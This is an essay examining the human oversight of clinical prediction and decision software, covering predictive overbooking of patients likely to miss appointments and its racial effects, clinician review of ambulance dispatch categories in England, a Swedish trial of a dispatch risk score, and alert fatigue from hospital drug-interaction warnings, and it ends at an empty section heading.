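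In the example with Ann, Ben and Carla, a change like this would make the schedule much worse, because putting Ann in the shared slot raises the chance of an overrun from 36% to 54%. A real clinic has many more patients to arrange, and probably many schedules that are almost equally good, which may be why the loss was only 1%. These results come from calculations on schedules, so we can't infer from them how patients or staff would respond, and a clinic with different attendance patterns might lose more.

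The results suggest that schedules can be made fairer without making predictions less accurate, although people often describe the problem as a trade-off between the two. The race-aware method used the most accurate predictions available and had almost the smallest gap, whereas the methods that discarded information produced worse schedules. The trade-off was between fairness and the old objective, and it was small.

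Some managers will not want race in a scheduling formula, on principle or because they fear a lawsuit. The usual reply is that ignoring race leaves Black patients waiting longer, as the second and third rows show. A more awkward problem is that the race-aware method compares group averages, so a poor white patient with a bad attendance record could get a shared slot every time without affecting the measured gap. Minimising the longest individual waits would protect that patient, but it cost more and left an 8% gap between the groups.

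Overbooking can also benefit the people it inconveniences. In one trial covered by Oikonomidi and colleagues, an endoscopy unit used predicted absences to open "fast track" places. Patients who accepted one were seen within two weeks, compared with the usual wait of more than 30 days, but they had no fixed time and risked a very long wait on the day. Black patients had about twice the odds of white patients of accepting. All the patients who accepted knew what they were agreeing to and got an earlier appointment in return. Ben and Carla get neither an explanation nor an earlier appointment, and I expect most patients would mind that more than the wait itself.

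### The same prediction used to offer help

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients, used a no-show model to decide which patients to call. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes a randomized trial of the calls. Researchers built the model in Epic's software and selected adult internal medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted risk of missing their appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers called a random selection of these patients. If a patient mentioned an obstacle, the scheduler could offer transport or a remote appointment.

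The university reported that Black patients who received calls had a no-show rate 36% lower than those who did not. Its announcement gives no underlying rates, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is close to the median reduction of 39% that Oikonomidi and colleagues found across three trials of calls to high-risk patients. They also concluded that such calls probably do not raise attendance, perhaps because some patients who would have missed the appointment without warning cancel instead. A cancellation still helps if it comes early enough for the clinic to fill the slot.

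Phoning high-risk patients does not always reduce missed appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, a 2026 study of MRI appointments, staff phoned 274 high-risk patients, and 21.9% of them missed their scans, compared with 22.0% of a control group. Patients who answered missed fewer scans than those who did not, but they may have been more likely to turn up anyway. The PAIR Center's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a much larger trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which added automated calls to text reminders for high-risk patients. No-shows fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, or roughly one fewer for every 59 patients assigned a call.

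Help with attending appointments can also be unequal. In another trial in the review by Oikonomidi and colleagues, trained staff phoned cancer patients to help them attend. The effect was significant for English speakers and for white and Black patients, but not for speakers of other languages or for Hispanic and Asian patients.

The main advantage of phoning is that the model's mistakes do less harm. If the model wrongly predicts that Ann will miss her visit, she gets an unnecessary call, whereas under predictive overbooking she gets a shared slot. Such mistakes appear to be common. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients at 12 clinics in north Texas. Given one patient who missed a visit and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient who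 missed it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The model also overstated how often high-risk patients would miss visits. A rough calculation from the published figures, which assumes that scores near the average are right, suggests that a patient with a score of 50% would miss about 33% of visits. If two such patients were booked into the same slot, both would arrive about 45% of the time, rather than the 25% implied by their scores. This ordinary prediction error would add to the harm that the objective doesn't count.

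For Black patients in Texas, the model's average prediction of missed visits was about 14% too low. This error would spare some of them a shared slot if a clinic used the predictions to overbook, but would leave some without a call if the clinic used them to choose whom to phone. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether a model is fair without knowing how the clinic will use its predictions.

### Who could have noticed

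The UCSF physicians raised their objection before launch, and they could act on it because they rebuilt the model and chose how the clinics would use it. Because the clinics never overbooked with the original model, nobody can say how much harm the objection prevented. The calculations by Samorani and colleagues make the danger plausible but do not measure it at UCSF.

They had authority only at their own hospital. More than 142 health-care organisations use Epic's model, according to Agovi and colleagues, and each has to decide what to do with the scores. Researchers still recommend overbooking. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, published in 2026, suggests adding an extra patient when the predicted absences across a whole session pass a threshold. Depending on which slot the extra patient gets, that might spread the waiting more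 evenly than booking the patients most likely to miss their appointments into shared slots.

A booking clerk handling one appointment at a time would have had little chance of seeing the problem. The clerk sees a caller, a free place and perhaps a risk score, and putting Ben with Carla looks sensible because it is the most efficient choice. The clerk may also have little time to think about it. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors*, which proposes an overbooking tool for rural clinics, assumes that schedulers will decide quickly. A clerk who books by telephone may never see the waiting room, and a receptionist who sees people waiting may not know that software chose them.

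The pattern would be easy to find with a tally. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients are Black, but 50% of its double-booked patients are. With the same error limits as in the earlier drift calculation, someone checking about 35 double-booked patients would have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. At four such patients a day, that would take nine working days.

Detecting a gap in waiting times takes more data. If Black patients wait 26 minutes on average and other patients wait 20, and individual waits typically vary by about 20 minutes around those averages, a reviewer would need about 140 patients from each group to detect the difference. A busy clinic could get that data from its check-in records in weeks, if someone decided to compare the groups.

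A clerk who suspected a problem could give Ben a slot of his own, but the program would probably then double-book the next riskiest patient. Relying on clerks' discretion could also do harm. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* points out that schedulers often choose which times to offer over the telephone, and that their biases could plausibly give minority patients later appointments.

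There is very little evidence on how clerks treat overbooking suggestions. Oikonomidi and colleagues report that staff in one trial liked being spared the uncertainty and mental effort of deciding whom to overbook, although the trial's researchers had not collected these opinions systematically. That relief could also make staff less inclined to question a suggestion. None of the eight studies in their review formally evaluated what staff or patients thought of the tools. Four years later, *Prediction without intervention* still criticizes studies of no-show models for leaving out who would act on the predictions and how to tell whether those actions had worked. Researchers have apparently yet to report how often clerks reject a suggested double-booking, or whether the patients they spare are the ones who would have waited longest.

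## Clinicians in ambulance dispatch

Ambulance control rooms in England employ paramedics and nurses to question the software's decisions. These clinicians can raise a caller's priority, lower it, or close the call without sending anyone. Their work sometimes rescues a patient whom the software ranked too low. It also sometimes saves the service a journey, which their managers have a strong interest in.

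### From a 999 call to a place in the queue

Most people who answer 999 calls have no clinical training. As *Why do ambulance services have different non-transport rates?* explains, they rely on one of two software systems, the Medical Priority Dispatch System or NHS Pathways. Both take the call handler through standard questions until the answers produce a priority category, according to *'Every day was a learning curve'*, a study of ambulance staff during the pandemic. The first few questions identify patients whose lives may be in immediate danger.

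NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the national rulebook for measuring performance, lists a standard for each category. The table compares these standards with the July 2026 results from NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026).

| Category | Standard: average | Standard: nine in ten within | July 2026: average | July 2026: nine in ten within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min | 14 min |
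| 2, emergency | 18 min | 40 min | 30 min | 61 min |
| 3, urgent | none | 2 h | 1 h 51 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 4, less urgent | none | 3 h | 2 h 25 min | 5 h 37 min |

A fifth category covers callers who probably need advice or another service. For Categories 2 to 4, the clock starts when the software produces a code, when a dispatcher assigns the first vehicle, or four minutes after the call connects, whichever comes first. The call then joins a list that dispatchers work through by category and time.

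Category 2 made up just over half of incidents in January 2026 (429,214 of 837,464), according to NHS Providers, which represents health-service organisations. The Independent notes that the category includes heart attacks and strokes but also burns and severe headaches. Even when the call handler follows the script and the computer orders the list correctly, a stroke patient can wait behind someone with a burn who rang two minutes earlier. This is an omitted harm, because the ordering ignores every difference within a category.

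### One call through Category 2 segmentation

Category 2 segmentation separates calls that need an ambulance at once from those a clinician may look at first. A national committee, the Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group, decides which codes belong in each group. *C2 Segmentation Training*, from South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), describes how the service applies these decisions. NHS Pathways records a patient's problem as a symptom group plus a more specific "discriminator", and the dispatch computer checks whether that pair is on the committee's list. About 40% of Category 2 calls qualify for a clinician to look at first, according to *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* (2023), a report in the health-service trade journal HSJ.

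Suppose a man rings with a severe headache, and his answers produce a code that makes the call eligible for review. A clinician called the *navigator* reads the record and accepts or rejects the call for review. SECAmb trains navigators to consider how many clinicians are free to phone patients, how busy the service is, and whether the call could end in something other than a Category 2 response. None of these factors measures the chance that the man is sicker than his code suggests, although SECAmb also trains navigators to choose the most appropriate option for each call.

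If the navigator rejects the call, it goes back to being an ordinary Category 2 call. Otherwise a clinician phones the man and assesses him using decision-support software, a step called clinical validation. The clinician can confirm, raise or lower the category, close the call with advice, or refer the man elsewhere, perhaps to a GP. The service can also send a taxi. The category can change only until an ambulance arrives.

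SECAmb's training, written for the national rollout in 2023/24, told dispatchers to send any available ambulance even if the clinician had not finished reviewing the call. NHS England's *Post-ARP Ambulance Systems Indicators* (2022) had also said that reassessment must not delay dispatch. There is a good argument for this, because a patient's triage code rests on a scripted conversation with a layperson, and some people with headaches are having strokes. Holding back a free crew would certainly delay help for that patient, and would benefit someone else only if another call came in. At SECAmb, a navigator who wanted a review after a crew had been assigned had to persuade the dispatcher to stand the crew down.

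The argument for reviewing calls before sending an ambulance is that a crew examining a harmless headache can't attend a stroke reported ten minutes later. HSJ reported that by July 2023, West Midlands Ambulance Service had begun holding some Category 2 calls for up to 23 minutes so that clinicians could finish reviewing them.

National policy has since moved the same way. Under NHS England's current rules, an eligible call is held back from dispatch for up to 5 minutes while the navigator reviews it, and for 10 more if the navigator accepts it. In the example, the man could wait until 14:18 before his call returned to its original place in the queue. Under extreme pressure, which each service judges for itself, the limits rise to 10 and 30 minutes, so the hold could last until 14:43. By then, nine in ten Category 2 patients should already have an ambulance with them.

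The hold often makes no difference to the patient, because when responses average half an hour, there may be no ambulance to send in the first 15 minutes anyway. It matters most when a crew is free nearby. The change also gives the clinician a kind of blocking authority, since the review now pauses the dispatch without the clinician having to persuade anyone.

### What the pilots found

NHS England told HSJ that the pilots had cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents. The Independent reported that nearly half the people who received a callback in London and the West Midlands were advised to use an alternative to an ambulance. These figures are hard to reconcile unless many eligible callers never completed a review. If clinicians had reached all of the 40% of Category 2 callers who were eligible and diverted half of them, a fifth of Category 2 calls, or roughly a tenth of all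 incidents, would have needed no ambulance. The likely explanation is that some ambulances arrived first, as HSJ reported.

Finding no adverse incidents does not rule out harm. If clinicians close 1,000 calls and nobody comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, by the usual rule of thumb of three divided by the number of cases. At January 2026 volumes, diverting half of all eligible callers would close about 2,800 calls a day across England, and a 0.3% rate would mean about eight people harmed each day. The 0.3% figure also assumes that somebody would notice each harm and connect it with the call. A patient who gets worse at home and goes to hospital by car may never appear in the ambulance service's records.

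Repeat contact is an obvious but crude measure. de Loor, Verheij and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of ambulance re-contacts after non-conveyance*, examined a year of records from one Dutch region. Of 13,879 cases in which a crew attended but did not take the patient to hospital, 585 (4.2%) led to another ambulance contact within 72 hours. They caution that the percentage alone has limited validity because it does not show why people called again. An illness may have taken its course, or the crew may have made a mistake. The Dutch crews had also examined their patients in person, so the figure is a poor guide to decisions made by telephone.

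Response times can't show whether the clinicians made a difference either. East of England Ambulance Service's *Changing our response to C2 calls* (2023) listed a shorter average Category 2 response time among the scheme's benefits. But response times also depend on how long crews queue outside hospitals. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data* (2026) reports that handovers of more than an hour were 23% less common in March 2026 than a year earlier, which would have freed crews whatever the clinicians did.

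The national statistics also lack a downgrade rate. NHS England asks services to sort reviewed calls into four outcomes: advice, referral, upgrade, and an ambulance response of the "same or lower" category. The last outcome combines patients whose priority a clinician confirmed with those whose priority a clinician reduced. The outcomes record the clinician's decision but not what happened to the patient afterwards.

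Two years after the rollout, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had assessed the merits of extending the London and West Midlands pilots nationally. The health minister, Smyth (2025), replied in *Ambulance Services*, "No such assessment has been made."

### Patients who are still waiting

A call's category describes the patient's condition at the time of the call, so someone has to check whether patients are getting worse while they wait. In July 2026, one in ten Category 3 patients waited more than four hours and twenty minutes. Clinicians in the control room may review low-priority calls that are still waiting and phone the patients. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) also requires services to give dispatchers clinical support for patients awaiting an ambulance.

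Call handlers without clinical training also make some of these welfare calls. Until October 2023, they could not lower a waiting patient's category during such a call. NHS England then removed that restriction, so a call handler can now move the patient down the queue if the approved script produces a lower category.

Before the service leaves a patient with a minor problem at home overnight, a clinician must carry out a structured assessment. If nobody answers the follow-up call in the morning, the service must raise the priority and send help. This rule is sensible because the patients least able to answer the phone may be the ones in most trouble.

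However, the recorded response time can hide how long a patient waited, because the clock restarts when a clinician moves the patient to a higher category. Suppose the man with the headache is still waiting at 14:35, a clinician upgrades him to Category 1, and an ambulance arrives at 14:42. The service records a seven-minute response, which matches the standard, although he waited 39 minutes after his first code. Restarting the clock is a fair way to measure how fast a service reacts once staff recognise an emergency, but managers can't see from the recorded time how long the emergency went unrecognised.

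Clinicians who check on waiting patients also have other work. At January's volumes, an average English service has about 500 eligible Category 2 calls a day, so the navigator gets one about every three minutes. SECAmb's *Cat 2 Validation Process* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, reports that 32.65% of calls have been accepted for review since the service's pilot began. If an average service accepted the same share of Category 2 calls and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 100 hours of clinicians' time a day, not counting work on Categories 3 and 4. On SECAmb's screen, Category 2 reviews are listed below the Category 3 and 4 reviews and among the suicide and overdose cases. When the team falls behind, a call to reassure a waiting patient is probably the easiest task to postpone.

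When a patient deteriorates unnoticed, an inquiry can lead an ambulance service to change its response. National rules let a service treat a type of call as more urgent than its national code suggests, for example after a serious incident or a coroner's ruling, but the service must still report its performance under that code. This change protects patients only in that service's region, because other services keep the old priority unless the national code changes.

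### A risk score that staff could ignore

A Swedish trial provides much stronger evidence on a narrower question. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions where nurses answer the emergency calls. The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority adults were waiting for it. A dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. Half the time, at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed the model's level of confidence. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. According to the trial's registry entry, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at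 Dispatch (MADLAD)*, staff were "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking.

The model used the nurses' notes and the answers to their scripted questions to predict abnormal findings when the crew arrived, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. Because these were only proxies for needing an ambulance, the researchers judged both the model and the staff by the National Early Warning Score, a standard summary of vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They calculated it from the first measurements taken after the call. A choice counted as correct if no other patient in the comparison had a higher score.

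Staff chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the risk score on screen and in 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7%. The improvement was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They also estimated some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that using different random numbers for those estimates could change whether the result was significant. The trial therefore gives moderate support for a small benefit.

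Staff sent the ambulance to the patient the model had marked in 80.9% of cases and chose someone else in the other 126 or so. Following the model every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%, or about 26 more cases, so by this measure the overrides made choices worse on balance. Staff overrode the model about as often when it was confident as when it wasn't, although its confident recommendations were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%). Compared with staff, the model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty or infection, and elderly people with general complaints.

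The trial does not settle whether staff should always follow the tool, because the comparison with full obedience was not part of its original plan. Vital signs also miss things that a nurse may hear on the telephone, such as severe pain or a frightened person alone in a house. The tool may also have changed how people worked. The median time from pressing the button to sending an ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. Staff may have found the decision easier, or they may have discussed it less, which would be a step towards automation bias.

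Still, the dispatchers seem to have liked the tool. The group with the score had more comparisons (969 against 876), and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when the score did not appear. In an earlier trial they cite, software that alerted staff to possible cardiac arrests had no effect, which its researchers attributed to staff not acting on the alerts.

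### Good judgement or pressure

English clinicians work under targets that the Swedish staff did not face in the trial. Under the 2026/27 specification, services must "maximise" Category 2 streaming and plan for a rising rate of "hear and treat" (calls resolved without an ambulance visit), but they must set the rate safely. In its *LAS 999 Winter Plan* (2025), London Ambulance Service promises clinical input into segmentation "to deliver a consistent Hear and Treat rate above 20%". When the rate fell in the East Midlands, board papers said it had deteriorated and was below plan, according to West Bridgford Wire's *EMAS response times improve but miss targets, board papers show*. In *Ambulance Services*, Smyth (March 2026) listed handling more Category 2 calls by telephone as one way to improve performance.

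Ambulance services resolved 70% more incidents a day by telephone in March 2026 than in March 2023, according to AACE, while journeys to hospital or other care rose by 11%. NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026) reported that the national rate reached 20.2% in June 2026, the highest on record.

A downgrade also improves the response-time figures without the ambulance arriving any sooner. Services report each incident under the category it has just before the ambulance arrives, so a 70-minute response is very late in Category 2 but comfortably on time in Category 3. If the clinician closes the call, the patient is not counted in the response times. Both effects occur whether or not the clinician's judgement was right.

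None of this proves that clinicians give way to pressure. Many Category 2 callers do not need an ambulance, and sending one to everybody leaves sicker people waiting. HSJ's *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust* reported in March 2025 that, by NHS England's figures, more telephone advice could avoid some 30,000 emergency journeys a month. A clinician who closes a call about a harmless headache may free an ambulance for someone having a stroke, but the decision will appear only in the headache patient's record.

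One could look for pressure by checking whether downgrades rise at busy times. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues took a similar approach to a different service, the NHS 111 helpline for urgent care, in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (2023). They compared about 200,000 reviews by clinicians to see how upgrading and downgrading varied with factors such as the time and length of the call. They noted that little was known about how such reviews change the urgency given to patients' needs.

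A rise in downgrades at busy times would be ambiguous, because clinicians should be stricter when ambulances are scarce. A headache that deserves an ambulance on a quiet afternoon may deserve only a telephone call on a snowy night. A downgrade is defensible if the ambulance then goes to someone sicker. The Swedish trial measured this by comparing patients who were competing for the same ambulance. An English service could make the same comparison for downgraded patients whom crews eventually see.

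Decisions to close a call by telephone are harder to check, because nobody examines the patient in person. Under SECAmb's original rules, a clinician could finish the review while a crew was already on the way, so for some patients the telephone decision could be compared with an examination soon afterwards. National rules now hold the ambulance back during the review, so there should be fewer of these cases.

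A service could estimate how many patients needed an ambulance by sending a crew to a random 2% of those whose calls clinicians were about to close. If an average service closes 200 reviewed Category 2 calls a day, that means four extra visits a day. After 75 days, crews would have examined 300 patients. If none had needed an ambulance, the true share among all such patients would probably be below 1%. Each visit would also lower the service's hear-and-treat rate.

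## Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares it with the patient's other drugs and warns of known interactions. Prescribers dismiss most of these warnings. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings as they become frequent and mostly unhelpful. Researchers have measured it most closely in hospital prescribing, because the software records each warning and what the prescriber did next.

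Most of the warnings are unhelpful because harm is rare, as with the false flags in ambulance dispatch. *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) examined 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals whose systems gave no interaction warnings. In 70.1% of admissions the patient had drugs that could interact, but an expert panel found harm in only 11 (0.9%). Software that warned about all 15,860 potential interactions would have produced more than 1,400 warnings for each patient harmed.

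### A hospital changes its record system

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston spent two decades refining its own short list of drug interactions that should trigger a warning. On 31 May 2015 it replaced its in-house record system with Epic's and adopted a commercial list of interactions with few changes. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared outpatient prescribing by 3,277 clinicians in the six months before the switch and the six months after. A warning counted as accepted if the prescriber cancelled the new drug or stopped the old one.

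Interruptive warnings, which prescribers must respond to before they can continue working, rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. The share of warnings that prescribers accepted fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe drug interactions and from 29.3% to 7.5% for those of medium severity.

The old system had a *hard stop* for the most severe interactions, which prevented anyone from ordering both drugs. The new system let prescribers override every warning. The 100% figure therefore doesn't measure how carefully doctors read the warnings. The medium-severity figures are a fairer comparison because prescribers could override those warnings in both systems.

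The new system issued about 11 warnings per 100 orders, compared with about 2 in the old one. Prescribers accepted 6.2% of them, down from 30.7%, so the number they accepted stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 per 100 orders. But they accepted far fewer of the most important warnings in the new system, as the counts for four drug pairs show.

| Drug pair | Severity | Accepted, old system | Accepted, new system |
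|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | most severe | 56 of 56 | 8 of 37 |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | most severe | 44 of 44 | 11 of 61 |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | medium | 212 of 716 (30%) | 158 of 1,773 (9%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | medium | 133 of 419 (32%) | 61 of 341 (18%) |

In these counts, prescribers also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs, so acceptance did not fall only because the commercial list was full of trivial interactions.

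Alert fatigue could explain that, and the hospital soon tested the idea by accident. On 1 March 2016 it hid the least severe warnings unless a prescriber asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction warnings that interrupted prescribers. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue was real but that other changes mattered more. However, prescribers also get warnings about allergies, doses and duplicate drugs, so this was a weaker test of fatigue than the halving suggests. The total number of warnings fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, compared with about 9 in the old system.

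Other possible causes are in the new system's design. The old system warned as soon as the doctor picked a drug, but the new one waited until the doctor signed the order, after most of the work was done. It then showed all the warnings together, and the doctor could dismiss them with one click. Prescribers no longer had to give a reason. Severe and mild warnings differed only in colour, icon and label.

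Wright and colleagues most emphasize the loss of distinct severity levels. An early version of the old system had also interrupted prescribers for every interaction. When the hospital introduced a hard stop for the most severe interactions and a passive on-screen note for the mildest, acceptance of medium-severity warnings rose from 10% to 29%. This is good evidence that the changes worked as a whole, but the passive notes also reduced the number of interruptions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from ranking warnings by severity and how much from interrupting prescribers less often. The researchers did not measure whether more patients were harmed after the switch to the new system.

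### More warnings, or the same one again

Alert fatigue might arise in at least two ways. People may get more information than they can sort through, or they may grow used to a particular warning and stop noticing it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data included 326,203 drug warnings and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

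Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by a tenth for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference.

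These clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, which left almost no room for a fall, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to drug warnings, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. The figure also compares clinicians with each other, so cause and effect could be reversed. A reminder about an overdue vaccination is likely to return until somebody gives the vaccine, so a clinician who ignores reminders would receive more of them.

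Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people simply get used to a warning. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had an early peak followed by a decline. It concerned flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The sample was small, however, and they cite another study in which responses to a recruitment alert for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

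Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year, and clinicians who had overridden a warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats. These overrides may be sensible, since a doctor learns nothing from a fourth warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for a year without trouble.

### When an override is the right decision

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated from 44 studies that prescribers override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%. Because rates vary so widely between studies, neither average is much use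 for predicting the rate at a particular hospital.

Many of these overrides are correct. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, needs the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic slows the removal of warfarin from the body, so the patient may bleed. A doctor with no good alternative can prescribe it anyway and order extra blood tests. The log records an override even though the doctor acted on the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes the same point about doctors who dismiss a warning and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing. In its survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the system moderately to very useful, despite the high override rate.

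Researchers usually judge whether overrides were appropriate by writing criteria for each type of warning, based on guidelines and earlier studies. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patient's chart and check the prescriber's reason against the criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Assessors within a study agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Some of that range must reflect real differences between hospitals and their warnings. It also suggests that high agreement shows only that assessors can apply the same criteria consistently, and that different criteria might have reversed their verdicts.

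The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which overrides are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, but took them from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. A prescriber's stated reason for an override can also be hard to verify. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that with many of the available reasons, the prescriber promises a future action, such as a blood test, but still has to order it separately.

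Expert judgements of whether an override was appropriate do have some connection with harm. In one of the studies that Poly and colleagues include, assessors examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and judged 81.6% appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Because appropriate overrides were so much more common, they still preceded about 55 of the roughly 130 such events, which a review of only the inappropriate overrides would have missed.

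A high override rate does not establish that staff have alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing how often staff dismiss different types of warning. Fatigue should make staff dismiss all types at similar rates. If they dismiss one type more than the others, they may be misjudging its importance or it may be poorly designed, and reducing the number of warnings would be the wrong remedy.

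Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can also fail to reveal useless alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians felt less fatigue from such alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Trials of remedies

Hospitals can show fewer warnings. A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units limited drug interaction warnings to combinations that are dangerous for intensive care patients. High-risk combinations fell by 12% after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that monitoring also improved and that patients left intensive care sooner. This is among the best evidence for selective warnings, but only five of the nine units had interaction warnings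 beforehand. The trial introduced them in the other four, so the 12% reduction is not purely the effect of showing fewer warnings.

Ranking warnings by severity appears to have a large effect on how doctors respond. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of faulty prescriptions at its mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The 52,146 reminders were close to useless. However, the levels covered different kinds of error, so some of the gap probably comes from doctors' own views of what is dangerous.

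A hard stop can delay treatment that patients need. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" against ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Prescribers gave up the second drug after 57.2% of these warnings, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, though none was harmed. Over 194 warnings, the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more joint prescriptions than the usual practice would have. Nobody knows how many of those 85 would have caused bleeding, so it is unclear whether preventing them justified the four delays.

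Hospitals can also involve someone other than the doctor. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a Japanese hospital where doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist to override a serious warning. Having to ask makes a doctor less likely to dismiss the warning by reflex. The recipient's profession may also matter. In the New York data, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings, compared with 0.2% for physicians.

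Evidence that drug warnings protect patients is limited. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined seven randomized trials and one cohort study, with a total of 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed their orders. The odds of the harms they targeted were 14% lower, but the plausible range was from 44% lower to 34% higher.

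That result does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. If 0.9% of patients suffer harm, as in the Australian hospitals, a trial needs about 5,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and more if it randomizes whole wards. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader review that also covers other medication warnings, is more positive. It finds moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted systems are associated with fewer medication errors and less harm.

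### When a reviewer raises the warning

Welfare reviewers can suffer from alert fatigue and can also cause it in the managers who receive their flags. A dispatcher who reports each missed meal separately sends the manager forty similar messages a month. The hospital evidence suggests sending one message that gives the count, the trend and the crews affected. Unlike a repeated drug warning, which often concerns a combination that the patient tolerates, the fortieth missed meal shows that nobody has fixed the schedule.

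The lesson about timing probably applies to staff objections too. An objection that a launch reviewer first raises at the final sign-off is like Epic's warnings at the Brigham, which reached doctors after they had done the work. If the reviewer objected while engineers were still choosing the objective, the objection would be easier for them to accept. Blocking authority resembles a hard stop, and the Philadelphia trial is a reason to reserve it for the gravest harms and to provide a quick way to lift a mistaken block.

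The percentages for drug warnings don't apply to flags raised by staff. Prescribers get about a thousand drug warnings a year from software, whereas a manager may get a few dozen flags from a colleague who can explain them in person. Motives also differ, since a doctor who overrides a warning usually wants the same thing as the people who wrote it, while a manager who accepts a flag about exhausted crews may have to pay for another ambulance.

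A manager who ignores flags may therefore still be paying attention. Comparing types of flag, as Ray and colleagues compared types of warning, could help to show why the manager ignores them. If the manager has stopped responding to flags of every kind, there may be too many of them, and merging or ranking them could help. If the manager fixes a wrong address the same day but leaves every request for longer breaks unanswered, better-written flags are unlikely to change much, and the reviewer needs to take the matter to someone else. The comparison requires the service to record what each flag asked for, what acting on it would have required and what the manager did about it.

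## Whether staff override the right decisions

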